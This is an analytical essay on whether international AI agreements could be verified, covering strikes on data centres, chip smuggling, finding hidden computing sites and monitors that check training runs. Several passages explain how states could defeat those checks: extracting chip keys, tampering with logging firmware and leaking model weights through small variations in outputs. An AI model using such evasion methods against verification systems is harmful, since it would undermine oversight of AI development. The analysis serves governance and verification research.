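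A narrow definition of exposure avoids many of these problems. The parties could promise not to put chips underground, build roofs above a certain thickness or station permanent defences within a certain distance of the site. Satellites and occasional visits could check most of that. No inspection of the site could confirm a promise that an attack would succeed, because that depends partly on the attacker.

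Identical buildings can therefore differ greatly in vulnerability. A data centre on the Persian Gulf is within reach of Iranian drones, while the same building in Nebraska is not. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI*, an essay that models strikes on AI computing, argues that a pre-emptive Chinese attack on American sites would be almost infeasible, because China would have to hit many more targets with forces less able to operate far from home. If so, the United States would be much harder to attack even with every data centre in both countries left exposed. Each government knows the range and number of its own missiles, so it can judge some of this without inspectors, but it can't be sure how well those missiles would do against the other side's defences.

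### What the strikes of March 2026 showed

There is now some evidence of what happens when weapons hit a data centre. Brookings reports that Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities in the Middle East on 1 March 2026. Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026) says drones hit two facilities in the United Arab Emirates directly, and a drone that landed near a third, in Bahrain, damaged it. Amazon said the strikes damaged structures and interrupted power, and that water from fire suppression caused further damage.

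Amazon warned of a "prolonged" recovery, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). In a later update, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*, the company said its service region in the Emirates could not reliably support customers and that restoring normal operations would take several months. Some customers' work continued to run normally.

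These strikes support the claim that ordinary data centres are easy to disrupt. Iran didn't need hypersonic missiles, and even a near miss did damage. But stopping a state from building a dominant AI system takes more than disrupting a cloud service for several months. Chips that have only lost power can run again once the owner restores it or moves them, whereas burnt or flooded chips may never work again. The reported damage isn't enough to tell how many chips an attack of this size would destroy at a large training site.

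The strikes also don't show that defence would work. Brookings lists reinforced construction, underground building, anti-drone jamming and air defence as possible protections, but warns that they are costly and may not reliably stop sustained swarms of cheap drones or attacks on the power supply. This partly supports MAIM's view that data centres are hard to protect. It also means that an observer can't tell whether an attack would cripple a site just by checking for visible defences.

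### Whether a state's chips are concentrated

Exposure can be checked one site at a time, but concentration depends on where all of a state's chips are and whether they can work together. At present, much of the computing is in large sites. The strike model in *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* uses Epoch AI's data to project where each country's chips will be, then estimates how long attacks would delay superintelligence. An attacker could destroy most of a rival's computing by hitting a few dozen sites, although each might need several hits on separate halls or power connections. Yet even losing 90% of existing chips caused little delay in the model, because more new chips were added each year than the year before. Attacking chip factories as well as data centres caused a longer delay. Attacks in the final year before superintelligence delayed it by at most three years in every scenario.

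Those figures rest on forecasts of chip production and software progress, and on the assumption that the victim keeps building as fast as before, so they are best read as a warning about the effects of concentration. An attack on a few sites could stop a training run, but the developer could save copies of the unfinished model elsewhere and resume when it had enough chips.

Developers have also begun to train single models across several sites. Google reported in 2025 that it had trained its Gemini 2.5 models on chips in more than one data centre. In November 2025 Microsoft announced that it had linked new AI sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta through a dedicated network so that they could work on the same training job. These sites are large and have very fast connections, so they don't show that a developer could do equally well with hundreds of small ones.

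When Epoch AI launched its database in November 2025, its best guess was that training at a single site would remain the norm for two more years. It expected the largest training run to need about 2.5 million H100-equivalents by then, while Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin would eventually have about 5 million. A single site also has fewer network connections to fail. But using several sites lets a company draw on spare electricity in different places, and Epoch AI called the outcome "far from clear".

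Companies can spread out their chips for ordinary commercial reasons, without meaning to evade an attack. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* describes how, in 2026, OpenAI dropped a plan to expand its Abilene site to 2.1 gigawatts and directed the extra capacity elsewhere. Microsoft then arranged to use a 900-megawatt site next door. Another Stargate site, just across the county line, could have two gigawatts and 4.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2028. OpenAI's computing is becoming more dispersed, even as some of its sites become enormous. It is unclear whether two adjacent sites with different users should count as one target or two.

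An agreement that required states not to disperse their chips would need a rule that handles such cases. It could require, for example, that a state's twenty largest sites hold at least 80% of its AI chips. Satellite estimates could help check the large sites, but calculating the percentage also requires knowing how many chips the state has elsewhere. A company that built several medium-sized data centres near its customers could also accidentally push the country's share below 80%.

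A rule that no training run may use chips at more than three sites would fit the purpose better, because it would leave ordinary services alone. But inspectors could enforce it only through workload verification, which agreed vulnerability was meant to make unnecessary. A restriction on fast connections between sites would be hard to check from outside, because fibre-optic cables run underground and carry ordinary traffic too. Inspectors would have to examine network equipment inside the buildings, and probably measure how much data passed through it.

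How much this matters depends on how small the linked sites can become. A training run on 2.5 million H100-equivalents could use half of the completed Fairwater site, thirteen sites of Omaha's 2026 size, or 125 sites with 20,000 H100-equivalents each. Each of those 125 sites would need only about 14 megawatts for its computers if it were as efficient as Omaha's third building. The Federation of American Scientists' methods work best for sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller ones can sit inside existing commercial buildings with few distinctive features. An attacker's first difficulty would therefore be finding the 125 sites.

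## Can anyone confirm that no large computing site is hidden?

No inspector could rule out a large hidden computing site today. The most detailed public database, Epoch AI's, locates a little under half of the world's AI computing. A treaty body with access to factories, buildings and staff could locate much more, and might be able to rule out a hidden 100-megawatt site, but ruling out a one-megawatt site would be far harder. Verifying agreed vulnerability and verifying a training cap involve the same search only if both require inspectors to find hidden sites of the same size.

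### Correct declarations and complete ones

Nuclear inspectors distinguish between a correct declaration, in which everything is true, and a complete one, which leaves nothing out. Suppose a state declares 40 data centres and the number of chips in each. Inspectors can check that the declaration is correct by visiting all 40 sites and counting the chips, but they won't learn from these visits whether the state has another data centre that it didn't declare.

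During the 1980s, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't use civilian nuclear material for weapons, visited the sites that Iraq had declared and found little wrong. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with much wider powers uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of the work had gone on at Tuwaitha, a complex that the IAEA had been visiting. Iraq's declarations had been mostly correct but badly incomplete, and the earlier inspectors had little power to look beyond what Iraq had declared.

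The IAEA's board responded in 1997 by approving the Additional Protocol, an extra, voluntary agreement. States that accept it must declare far more, including their uranium mines and their manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges. Inspectors can visit other locations, usually with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces for traces of nuclear material. Inspectors of AI sites could have similar rights to declarations and visits, but chips leave no such traces, so once the owner had removed them, inspectors would find only an empty hall and its electricity supply.

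Western intelligence agencies watched Iran build the Fordow tunnel complex in a mountain near the city of Qom, and concluded that it was for enriching uranium. On 21 September 2009 Iran told the IAEA that it was building a second enrichment plant. Four days later the American, British and French leaders announced that they had already known about it, and American officials said Iran had disclosed the plant because it had learned that it was no longer secret. IAEA inspectors visited in October, before the plant had enriched any uranium.

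Fordow supports the view that a state can't easily bury a large site unnoticed. However, spies and satellites found it, rather than routine inspections. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. Fordow also doesn't show how often such searches succeed, because nobody can count the sites that remain secret.

### Following chips from the factory

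Inspectors could look for hidden buildings or for missing chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect tracking the chips to be more reliable than searching for buildings. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors would have only a small number of factories to watch. Covert data centres may be hard to detect, and better methods of distributed training will let many small ones train a model together.

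The tracking would begin with an inventory of chips, built from declarations, inspections and factory records. Inspectors would then have to monitor where the chips are. They could count the chips in each data centre and install cameras to show that none leave. Or each chip could report its location by exchanging signals with servers around the world. A signal can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is near the server. But the chip proves its identity with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could make a different machine answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections could begin immediately if governments allowed them, while location reports probably need more secure chips.

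Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors check the locations and owners of random samples of chips, from manufacture to destruction, instead of checking every chip. If a state has secretly moved a fraction *f* of its registered chips, an inspector who asks to see *n* of them at random has a probability of 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n* of finding at least one missing.

Suppose a state has registered two million chips, roughly China's total in H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 based on Epoch AI's figures. If it has moved 80,000 of them, or 4%, an inspector who checks a random sample of 100 has about a 98% chance of finding at least one missing. If it has moved only 1,000, that chance falls to about 5%, and the inspector would need to check around 6,000 chips to raise it to 95%.

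But this tests only whether the register is correct. The inspector draws the sample from the register, so it can't include a chip that was never registered. To test whether the register is complete, the inspector needs another list that the declaring state didn't write, such as the factory's sales records. Such records exist for Nvidia's chips, but according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing, at least by the chips' rated speed. American inspectors would therefore need access to Chinese chip factories and a way to check how many chips those factories had made before the agreement. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that existing chips would be a challenge but say that inspectors could perhaps trace many of them retroactively.

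### Searching for the building

Analysts can usually recognise an AI data centre once they have a good image of it, but they need a reason to look there. Epoch AI says it found some of Amazon's data centres in Mississippi after a newspaper report pointed its analysts to Madison County. They looked there for large areas of freshly cleared land, then zoomed in and compared the buildings with an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. They have also found sites by luck, such as Amazon and Microsoft data centres in Ohio that they spotted while looking for one of Meta's.

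A government hiding a site would try not to leave such leads. Some signs are also weaker outside the United States. Epoch AI notes that Chinese substations are often inside plain rectangular buildings, although the cables coming out of them are still visible.

Electricity records could also provide leads, but a 100-megawatt site would use less than a ten-thousandth of China's electricity, too little to stand out in national figures. Inspectors would have to compare supply and demand district by district, and a site with its own power plant might not appear in the grid's records. Baker and colleagues prefer to account for chips because electricity has many other uses.

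How well these searches work depends heavily on the size of the site. Epoch AI warns that it will miss some obscure sites, and that the many data centres below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of computing. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement to other methods, since images may not reveal a data centre that is underwater or otherwise well concealed.

### How much computing the public estimates leave unlocated

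Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* put the world's AI computing at around 20 million H100-equivalents in May 2026. Nobody has counted these chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* bases its estimates mainly on company revenues, chip prices and media reports, and the high end of most ranges is about twice the low end. The estimates cover the five largest designers of AI chips and include chips that owners have retired.

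Even careful accounts of this sort contain large errors. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records an April correction to its estimates of who owns the chips. Although no one was trying to deceive Epoch's analysts, they had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from a catch-all category, which inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%.

Epoch AI has quickly increased the share of the world's AI computing that it can locate. When it launched its database in November 2025, it had located about 15%, at 13 American sites. By 16 September 2026, the database covered 86 sites and 44% of the total, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. On 3 December, Epoch AI estimated the share at 46%, with a 90% chance that the true figure lay between 30% and 79%. Even at 79%, more than four million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents would remain unlocated.

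Most of the chips missing from Epoch AI's data are probably not secret. Epoch AI concentrates on big sites, mostly in the United States and mostly opened since 2024, and the owners of other sites could report them under an agreement. The low coverage shows the limits of what outsiders can find without legal powers, and they can find less in China. The US Federal Reserve (2026) treats the figures for Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds because coverage is limited and information about China's computing infrastructure is scarce.

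### What smuggling reveals about chip accounting

Chip smuggling is a closer test, because smugglers try to keep their chips out of the accounts. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) used two methods to estimate how many of these chips had reached China anyway.

One method adds up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which come to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The second method multiplies the number of sellers in China by the amount each sells. The methods gave median estimates of 530,000 and 700,000, which Epoch AI combined into 660,000. That would be about 3% of the world's AI computing and a third of China's.

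Two earlier estimates were lower. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips, implying a stock of around 100,000 H100s. It called this data patchy and probably unreliable, and used it alongside press reports. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk then extended this work to 2025.

| Estimate of chips smuggled into China | Period | Median or central figure | 90% range |
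|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Epoch AI and ChinaTalk both built on the CNAS method, so the similarity of these figures is less reassuring than agreement between independent estimates would be. Epoch AI's result also depends heavily on the share of smuggling that it assumed investigators detect, which was between 10% and 80%, with a median of 25%. It based this assumption partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and no one knows whether chip smuggling is detected at similar rates.

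Comparing records from different places can expose gaps. Customs officers normally record a shipment when it leaves one country and again when it arrives in another. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. According to press reports, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The 50,000 missing chips would have the computing power of roughly 111,000 H100s. The suspicion that they went to China is unproven, and Epoch AI's estimate allows for the possibility that none did.

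These comparisons work only where someone has kept a record. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found diverted chips in six months of government records and said its findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume. Customs data also omit chips that never cross a border, including most of Huawei's.

Unlike American export officials, treaty inspectors could visit Chinese data centres, question staff and demand explanations for missing chips. But they would face a government with its own factories and intelligence service, which could hide chips far more thoroughly than a network of traders who have to advertise for customers.

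### Relying on people who know

A large hidden site would need builders, electricians, engineers and suppliers, any of whom might reveal it. Developing the models also takes many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and these counts exclude data centre builders and many others who might notice a violation.

They suggest letting employees read parts of their employer's declaration in confidence and meet inspectors regularly in person, so that the employer could not easily silence them. Inspectors could also accept anonymous reports and pay rewards. Interviews might draw information even from people who don't mean to reveal anything, since people who lie as a group have to keep their stories consistent.

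Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective. Baker and colleagues say this is unclear, because it depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. The caution of Baker and colleagues seems right for a state project, since an engineer at a secret military site may think that hiding it is patriotic and may expect to go to prison for reporting it. As AI systems take over more of the research, fewer people will need to know about the site, although someone will still have to build and maintain it.

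Spies can work without the other state's consent, but it is hard for a government to then persuade its allies, or the accused state, without revealing how it knows. A third country can't check the evidence, and the accused state can say the accuser made it up.

A challenge inspection, in which inspectors demand to visit a suspect place at short notice, could settle such a dispute. Within a few hours, they would know whether the building held thousands of AI chips, without needing to learn what the chips were computing. They could also visit declared sites during construction to check for hidden rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants. But inspectors need leads to know which places to request, and a government might refuse a visit to protect an unrelated military secret. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors can treat a refusal as evidence of a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation.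 Each state would probably want exceptions for its most sensitive bases, which are good places to hide a computing site.

Combining methods helps because avoiding one can expose a state to another. Baker and colleagues give the example of a state that builds a data centre underwater to hide it from satellites. The state may then have to hire one of the few companies that know how to build one, and the company's staff could report it. If chip records, satellite searches and informants each had an independent 50% chance of exposing a site, the site would have a one in eight chance of escaping all three. The real odds would be worse for inspectors, since a government that keeps one kind of secret well probably keeps the others well too.

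### How small a hidden site matters

Whether this is good enough depends on how many hidden chips inspectors have to find. Assume, as in the earlier examples, that each chip can perform 10^15 FLOP per second and that a training run achieves 40% of this. Assume also that each chip needs 1.2 kilowatts, excluding cooling.

| Hidden chips | Power | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
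|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.2 MW | 29 days | 40 years |
| 10,000 | 12 MW | 3 days | 4 years |
| 80,000 | 96 MW | 9 hours | 6 months |

The lower figure, 10^24 FLOP, is the limit in MIRI's proposed treaty. The higher figure is roughly Epoch AI's estimate of the compute xAI used to train its Grok 4 model.

To enforce a cap of 10^24 FLOP, inspectors would have to be confident of finding a hidden stock of 1,000 chips. If an agreement to stay vulnerable covered only projects of 5 × 10^26 FLOP or more, they could overlook stocks much smaller than 80,000 chips. If China has two million chips, 1,000 is 0.05% of its stock and 80,000 is 4%. China would have a harder job checking the United States, which has around 14 million H100-equivalents if it holds 72% of the world stock, as Epoch AI estimates. Of the US stock, 1,000 chips would be 0.007% and 80,000 would be about 0.6%.

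The objection to agreed vulnerability assumes that both agreements require the same search for hidden sites. This is true only if both must rule out the same amount of hidden computing. With a training cap of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, they would, and the objection would be right on this point. With a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the searches overlap only in part, so inspectors could be good enough at finding large hidden sites to verify agreed vulnerability and still be nowhere near able to verify the cap.

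Even the coarser search is beyond today's public methods. The low end of Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips, 290,000 H100-equivalents, is more than three times what a 5 × 10^26 FLOP run would need, and Megaspeed's missing chips alone would be enough for that run. But a site with 80,000 chips would be a major one by Chinese standards. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, which works out at about 78,000 H100-equivalents.

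The chip and power figures are also less fixed than the table suggests. Epoch AI believes that most leading developers now train with 8-bit numbers, a less precise kind of arithmetic that an H100 performs about twice as fast. A developer who achieved the same 40% would need half as many chips. Newer chips also do more computation per watt. Epoch AI's estimates for Colossus 2 in Memphis, the site with the most AI computing capacity, imply about 0.85 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At that rate, the equivalent of 80,000 H100s would need about 68 megawatts. Inspectors who looked only for 100-megawatt sites could therefore miss the projects they were meant to find, so a threshold based on computing capacity would be safer.

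A state could also split the chips among smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that distributed training may let groups of about 5,000 chips take part in a single large run. Sixteen such groups, each using about six megawatts, would make up the 80,000. Scher and Thiergart expect this mainly where an agreement prohibits large training runs, because developers who are free to train openly will probably use a few large data centres.

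A state that wants a larger model than a cap allows has to cheat, and hiding chips is one of the main ways to do it. If states instead agree to keep their sites vulnerable, it can train the model openly and needs a hidden site only to protect its work from attack. Fewer states might therefore try to hide anything, but those that did would be planning something their rivals would want to destroy.

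### As training needs less computation

The amount of hidden computing that matters will change over time. Baker and colleagues expect violations to become easier as factories produce more and better chips and developers find ways to reach the same capability with less computation.

Suppose the computation needed for a given capability halves every year. A model that takes 80,000 chips six months to train today could be trained in the same time with 10,000 chips three years from now, and with about 1,250 six years from now. By then, inspectors looking for sites that could train such a model would have to find sites almost as small as those they must find now to verify a 10^24 FLOP cap, whichever agreement they were checking.

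The stock of AI chips that inspectors have to account for is growing. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If inspectors could account for all but 1% of a world stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, they would be missing 200,000. If the stock also grew by a factor of 2.5 over a year, the same 1% would be 500,000.

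The parties to a cap on AI training would have to keep lowering it to hold back the same capabilities, and with each reduction, inspectors would need to find smaller hidden stocks of computing hardware.

An agreement to stay vulnerable has no numerical limit to lower, so the effect of better training methods on the hidden stock that matters depends on what states fear. If they fear only that a rival will get far ahead, that stock might not shrink much, because a hidden project would have to outdo the models both sides were training openly, which would also be improving. If they fear a fixed level of capability, such as an AI that can automate AI research, the stock that matters shrinks with every improvement in training methods. MAIM is mainly meant to address this second kind of fear.

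Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could indefinitely prevent the use of a fixed amount of computing or the development of a particular capability. They think inspectors could instead monitor the most advanced AI, giving governments time to prepare defences before weaker actors caught up. To gain more time, governments could limit the manufacture of chips and perhaps the large experiments that lead to more efficient training. Limits on manufacture could accompany either agreement, but limits on experiments would be much harder to combine with agreed vulnerability, because inspectors would have to know what the chips were computing.

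## What more does it take to verify a cap on training?

Once inspectors know where a country's AI chips are, checking a cap on training could take very little extra work or a great deal, depending on what the cap still lets the chips do. If states agree to switch most of their chips off, inspectors only have to confirm that the chips are off. If the chips may still be used to answer users' questions but not to train a large model, inspectors have to find out what the chips are computing. Nobody has yet built a system that could do this reliably against a government determined to cheat.

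### Switching chips off or cutting their cables

Chips can't compute without power, so inspectors could disconnect racks of chips and seal them, or move the chips to a guarded warehouse, then return from time to time to check the seals and recount the chips. They wouldn't need to see any code or data, and they would already have a list of chips from their search for hidden sites.

A crude cap on running chips either stops most of a state's ordinary AI services or leaves room for very large training runs. On the H100 figures used so far, 8,000 chips would take about a year to perform 10^26 FLOP. To prevent anyone in China from finishing a model of that size within a year, the Chinese government would have to switch off all but 8,000 of the country's roughly two million H100-equivalents, or 99.6% of them. If it left them all on, they could perform about 2.5 × 10^28 FLOP in a year, enough for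 250 such models.

A milder measure leaves the chips on but removes the fast cables between them. Chips training a model together constantly exchange updates to its weights, while chips answering questions mostly send and receive text. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* puts the speed of the cables between racks at about 400 gigabytes per second. An update to a trillion-weight model, at one byte per weight, would cross such a cable in 2.5 seconds. At 100 kilobytes per second, which the essay describes as close to the minimum for serving text, the same update would take 116 days.

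According to the essay, governments could securely remove the cables, or limit their speed, with a year's preparation. Scher and Thiergart also like this approach. They describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology. Inspectors would need physical access to the chips but not access to the code.

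Slow cables hinder large training runs only while training needs so much communication. According to the essay, existing methods can already cut that communication at least a thousandfold without making the model much worse, and researchers may find better ones. So large training runs might continue even after inspectors confirmed that the fast cables were gone.

### Checking a record without reading all of it

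A finer cap would forbid only training runs above the limit, so developers could still use their chips to answer questions and train small models. Inspectors can't watch every calculation, so most proposals have the developer keep records that inspectors check at random, much as an auditor checks a company's accounts.

The method relies on hashes. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing any part of the file gives a different hash, and nobody can work back from the hash to the file. A developer that hands over hashes has therefore committed itself to its records without showing them to anyone. The check then goes roughly like this:

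1. **Commit.** During training, the developer stores the training data, the settings and regular copies of the weights, and gives inspectors a hash of each.
2. **Record the traffic.** A device on the data centre's cables makes its own hashes of the data going in and out.
3. **Sample.** Inspectors choose stretches of the record at random, after the developer has committed to all of it.
4. **Recompute.** The developer loads the data for those stretches into a trusted computer, which repeats the calculation. Starting from one saved copy of the weights, it should arrive at the next.
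5. **Compare.** The computer checks its results against the developer's hashes and the recorded traffic, and reports little more than whether they match.
6. **Add up.** Inspectors compare the computation in all the declared work with what the chips could have done in that time.

Verifiers can keep the computation manageable by repeating only a random sample of the training run. Cankaya calculates in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper, that 300 random checks have a 95% chance of catching a developer that has falsified 1% of its record. Catching one that has falsified only 0.1% takes about 3,000. These numbers don't grow with the length of the record. If a training run consists of 100,000 stretches, 300 checks mean repeating 0.3% of it.

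Recomputing can produce a mismatch even when the developer is honest. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and AI chips don't always add in the same order. Cankaya thinks developers can solve this by recording details such as the type of chip, the software version and how many requests the chip handled together. Faulty equipment would still cause some mismatches. If one in a thousand checks failed even though the developer was honest, 3,000 checks would produce about three false alarms. The two governments would need to agree beforehand on how to investigate them, or each alarm could become a diplomatic dispute.

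The records could also help inspectors catch linked runs, in which a developer continues one training run but reports the continuation as a new run. A new model starts from random weights, which the developer can reproduce from a short number called a seed. If a run starts from weights that no seed produces, inspectors can ask for the earlier run that produced them and add its computation to the total.

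In a country with many chips, the most demanding step is adding up all the computing. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take only 0.4% of what two million H100s can do in a year. If inspectors accounted for 99% of that computing, the remaining 1% would still be enough for two such runs, provided the developer could combine the unexplained time into one project. That would be hard if the unexplained time consisted of brief faults and idle moments on thousands of machines, but inspectors would have to show that it did. Scher and Thiergart say that showing too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation is "non-trivial" for most methods.

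### Monitors inside the chip, beside it or on the cable

The idea of checking training by sampling goes back largely to Shavit (2023), *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* Shavit proposes putting a monitor in the chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip. At random moments, perhaps once every ten days, the firmware would copy the part of the model's weights then in the chip's memory and keep a hash of it. The timing has to be random because a developer who could predict it could swap in innocent weights just before each copy. An inspector who later examined the chip could demand the record of the training that produced those weights and test whether it was genuine.

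An inspector needs to find only one chip that took part in a forbidden run. Shavit calculates that examining 60 chips a year from an owner of 100,000 H100s gives a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10^26 FLOP. Catching a run the size of GPT-3, at 3 × 10^23 FLOP, would take about 24,000 examinations. These figures apply to runs that reach at least twice the limit, because a copy of the model's weights made before a run passes the limit is not evidence of a violation.

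A lower cap requires many more examinations. By the same formula, a world stock of 20 million H100-equivalents would need about 3,000 examinations a year under a cap of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and 1.5 million under the 10^24 FLOP cap in MIRI's proposed treaty. Shavit assumes that one inspector can examine at least 1,000 chips a year. At 1,000 a year, the higher cap would need three inspectors for this task and the lower one 1,500. For comparison, the IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021.

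Those numbers depend on the chips logging accurately. A state that owns a chip can take it apart, and Shavit accepts that the state could defeat the chip's security. Shavit's proposal relies on inspectors to notice the damage afterwards. By 2023 companies had sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary features. Shavit also found no straightforward way for a chip to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing such as climate modelling, so the proposal would exempt some chips from logging at first.

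Later designs are meant to avoid relying on the chip. Scher and Thiergart discuss putting a secure processor next to each AI chip, inside an enclosure that could destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. The processor could compare the chip's memory with what the developer has declared. Both governments would have to trust the processor, which may be difficult. Cankaya points out that nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronic devices that rivals can both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple ones.

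In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, published by Oxford's AI governance institute, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) move the monitor to the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. Their device hashes all the data that crosses those cables and sends only the hashes to the inspecting side. A glass splitter gives the data centre's owner an identical copy, so the owner can recalculate the hashes and confirm that nothing else is being sent. Each side supplies its own processors and checks the other's, so neither has to trust a chip its rival made.

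The device is meant to stop a developer from secretly getting the results of a forbidden computation out of the building, but it doesn't directly prevent the computation. It also doesn't address hidden sites, and it works only if the monitored cables are the sole way out, which guards and sensors would have to ensure. Even then, a developer could leak some information by hiding it in the slight variations that occur in an AI model's answers for technical reasons. In the worst case that Cankaya and colleagues consider, a site with 200,000 chips could leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. Methods that make the model's answers exactly repeatable would prevent most of this leakage, and some developers already use them.

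Cankaya's later working paper extends the same idea to recorders placed around groups of a few hundred chips. This suits inference, because a group that size can serve a model by itself and exchange little more than text with the outside. Training is harder to monitor this way, because inspectors would have to draw the boundary around the whole cluster or record the enormous flow of data between the chips. A cap that allows medium-sized training runs may therefore be harder to check than a ban on all training at certain sites.

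### Where to recompute the samples

Inspectors need somewhere to rerun the samples, whichever monitor they use. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that both sides have verified, which would run the checks without revealing the data. Scher and Thiergart call computing facilities that both sides trust "a tall order". Governments would also have to install purpose-built verification hardware in the data centres they wanted to monitor.

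Cankaya would instead put three small computer clusters in an isolated room at the monitored site, one belonging to the owner's side, one to the inspecting side and one to a third party. All three would receive the same data and repeat the same calculation, and a result could leave the room only if their answers matched. Tampering with one cluster therefore wouldn't be enough to falsify the result. Both sides would have to trust the simple optical parts that connect the clusters, but they could examine those parts under a microscope.

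A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need for that room by letting the developer prove mathematically that a calculation was correct without revealing the data that went into it. The inspecting side would need to trust the mathematics and the software that checks the proof, but would never have its own equipment near the developer's secrets.

Such proofs are slow. In one demonstration that Cankaya cites, an Nvidia A100 chip took 803 seconds to prove a single pass of about 2,000 word fragments through a model with 13 billion weights, while the pass itself would take that chip roughly half a second. Still, proving 3,000 randomly chosen passes would take about 670 chip-hours, which is very little for a large data centre, so the slowness may be tolerable for inference on small models. There is less evidence about training. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) breaks down the resources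 needed to prove inference, small-scale training and a light form of fine-tuning, and lists seven problems that researchers must still solve before proofs are practical.

Baker and colleagues would combine technical methods (features built into chips, recorders on cables and physical sensors) with methods that rely on people (whistleblowing, interviews and spying). Ideally, each could catch a violation by itself. The methods that rely on people could also expose hidden sites, and they could start soonest. The technical ones could probably be circumvented until engineers had made substantial progress.

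| Proposal | What governments must install | Who must trust it | Built or tested | Estimated time to readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Logging firmware on chips; stored training records | Both sides must trust the firmware, with inspections as a backup | Design only | None given |
| Scher and Thiergart | Secure processors beside chips, or slow connections between groups of chips | Both sides must trust the processors; slow connections need only inspection | Mostly at the research stage | Under two years to design and test one version of the processor |
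| Baker and colleagues | Chip features, cable recorders, sensors and small trusted clusters | Both sides must vet the devices | Many parts unbuilt or not tested against attack | No date for the devices |
| Harack and colleagues | Verification hardware in data centres and a shared facility for recomputing | Both sides must verify the shared facility | Not built | A few years, or five at most, of serious effort |
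| Cankaya and colleagues | A recorder on every outside cable | Each side trusts its own processors | Simulated in software | A few months for a demonstration device |
| Cankaya | Recorders around groups of chips, and an isolated room with three clusters | Each side trusts its own cluster | Working draft, no full prototype | Aims for weeks or months to deploy |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Proving software and extra computers | Both sides must trust the mathematics and the software | Demonstrated on small models | No date |

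### What the first experiments show

Researchers have started to test some of the steps. *ReplayAudit* (2026) implements commitment, sampling and recomputation for a customer who pays another company to fine-tune a language model, which means training a finished model a little further. The tested version chose its samples with random numbers from a local computer and couldn't prove that the training data came from the declared collection. Those shortcuts are reasonable in a first test, but rival governments would want random numbers that neither side could control, and probably proof of where the data came from.

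*Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes a record of a training run that inspectors could check with much less work than repeating the run. The checking would still grow in proportion to the run's length. Such records could suit the medium-sized runs that a cap permits, since inspectors would have to confirm the size of each one.

Other researchers are trying to recognise training from outside the chip, using the chip's electricity use. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) describes a program that sorts recordings of physical signals into training, inference and work unrelated to AI. The program recognised between 94% and 100% of ordinary training. Updates to the model's weights stood out most, because inference involves nothing similar. The study also tested four ways of disguising training, and all of them changed the signal.

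*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) used electrical measurements from one Nvidia H200, a newer chip than the H100. But a treaty would have to cover buildings with tens of thousands of chips, often doing several jobs at once. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) looks at a whole data centre, but it uses artificial power readings because real ones weren't available.

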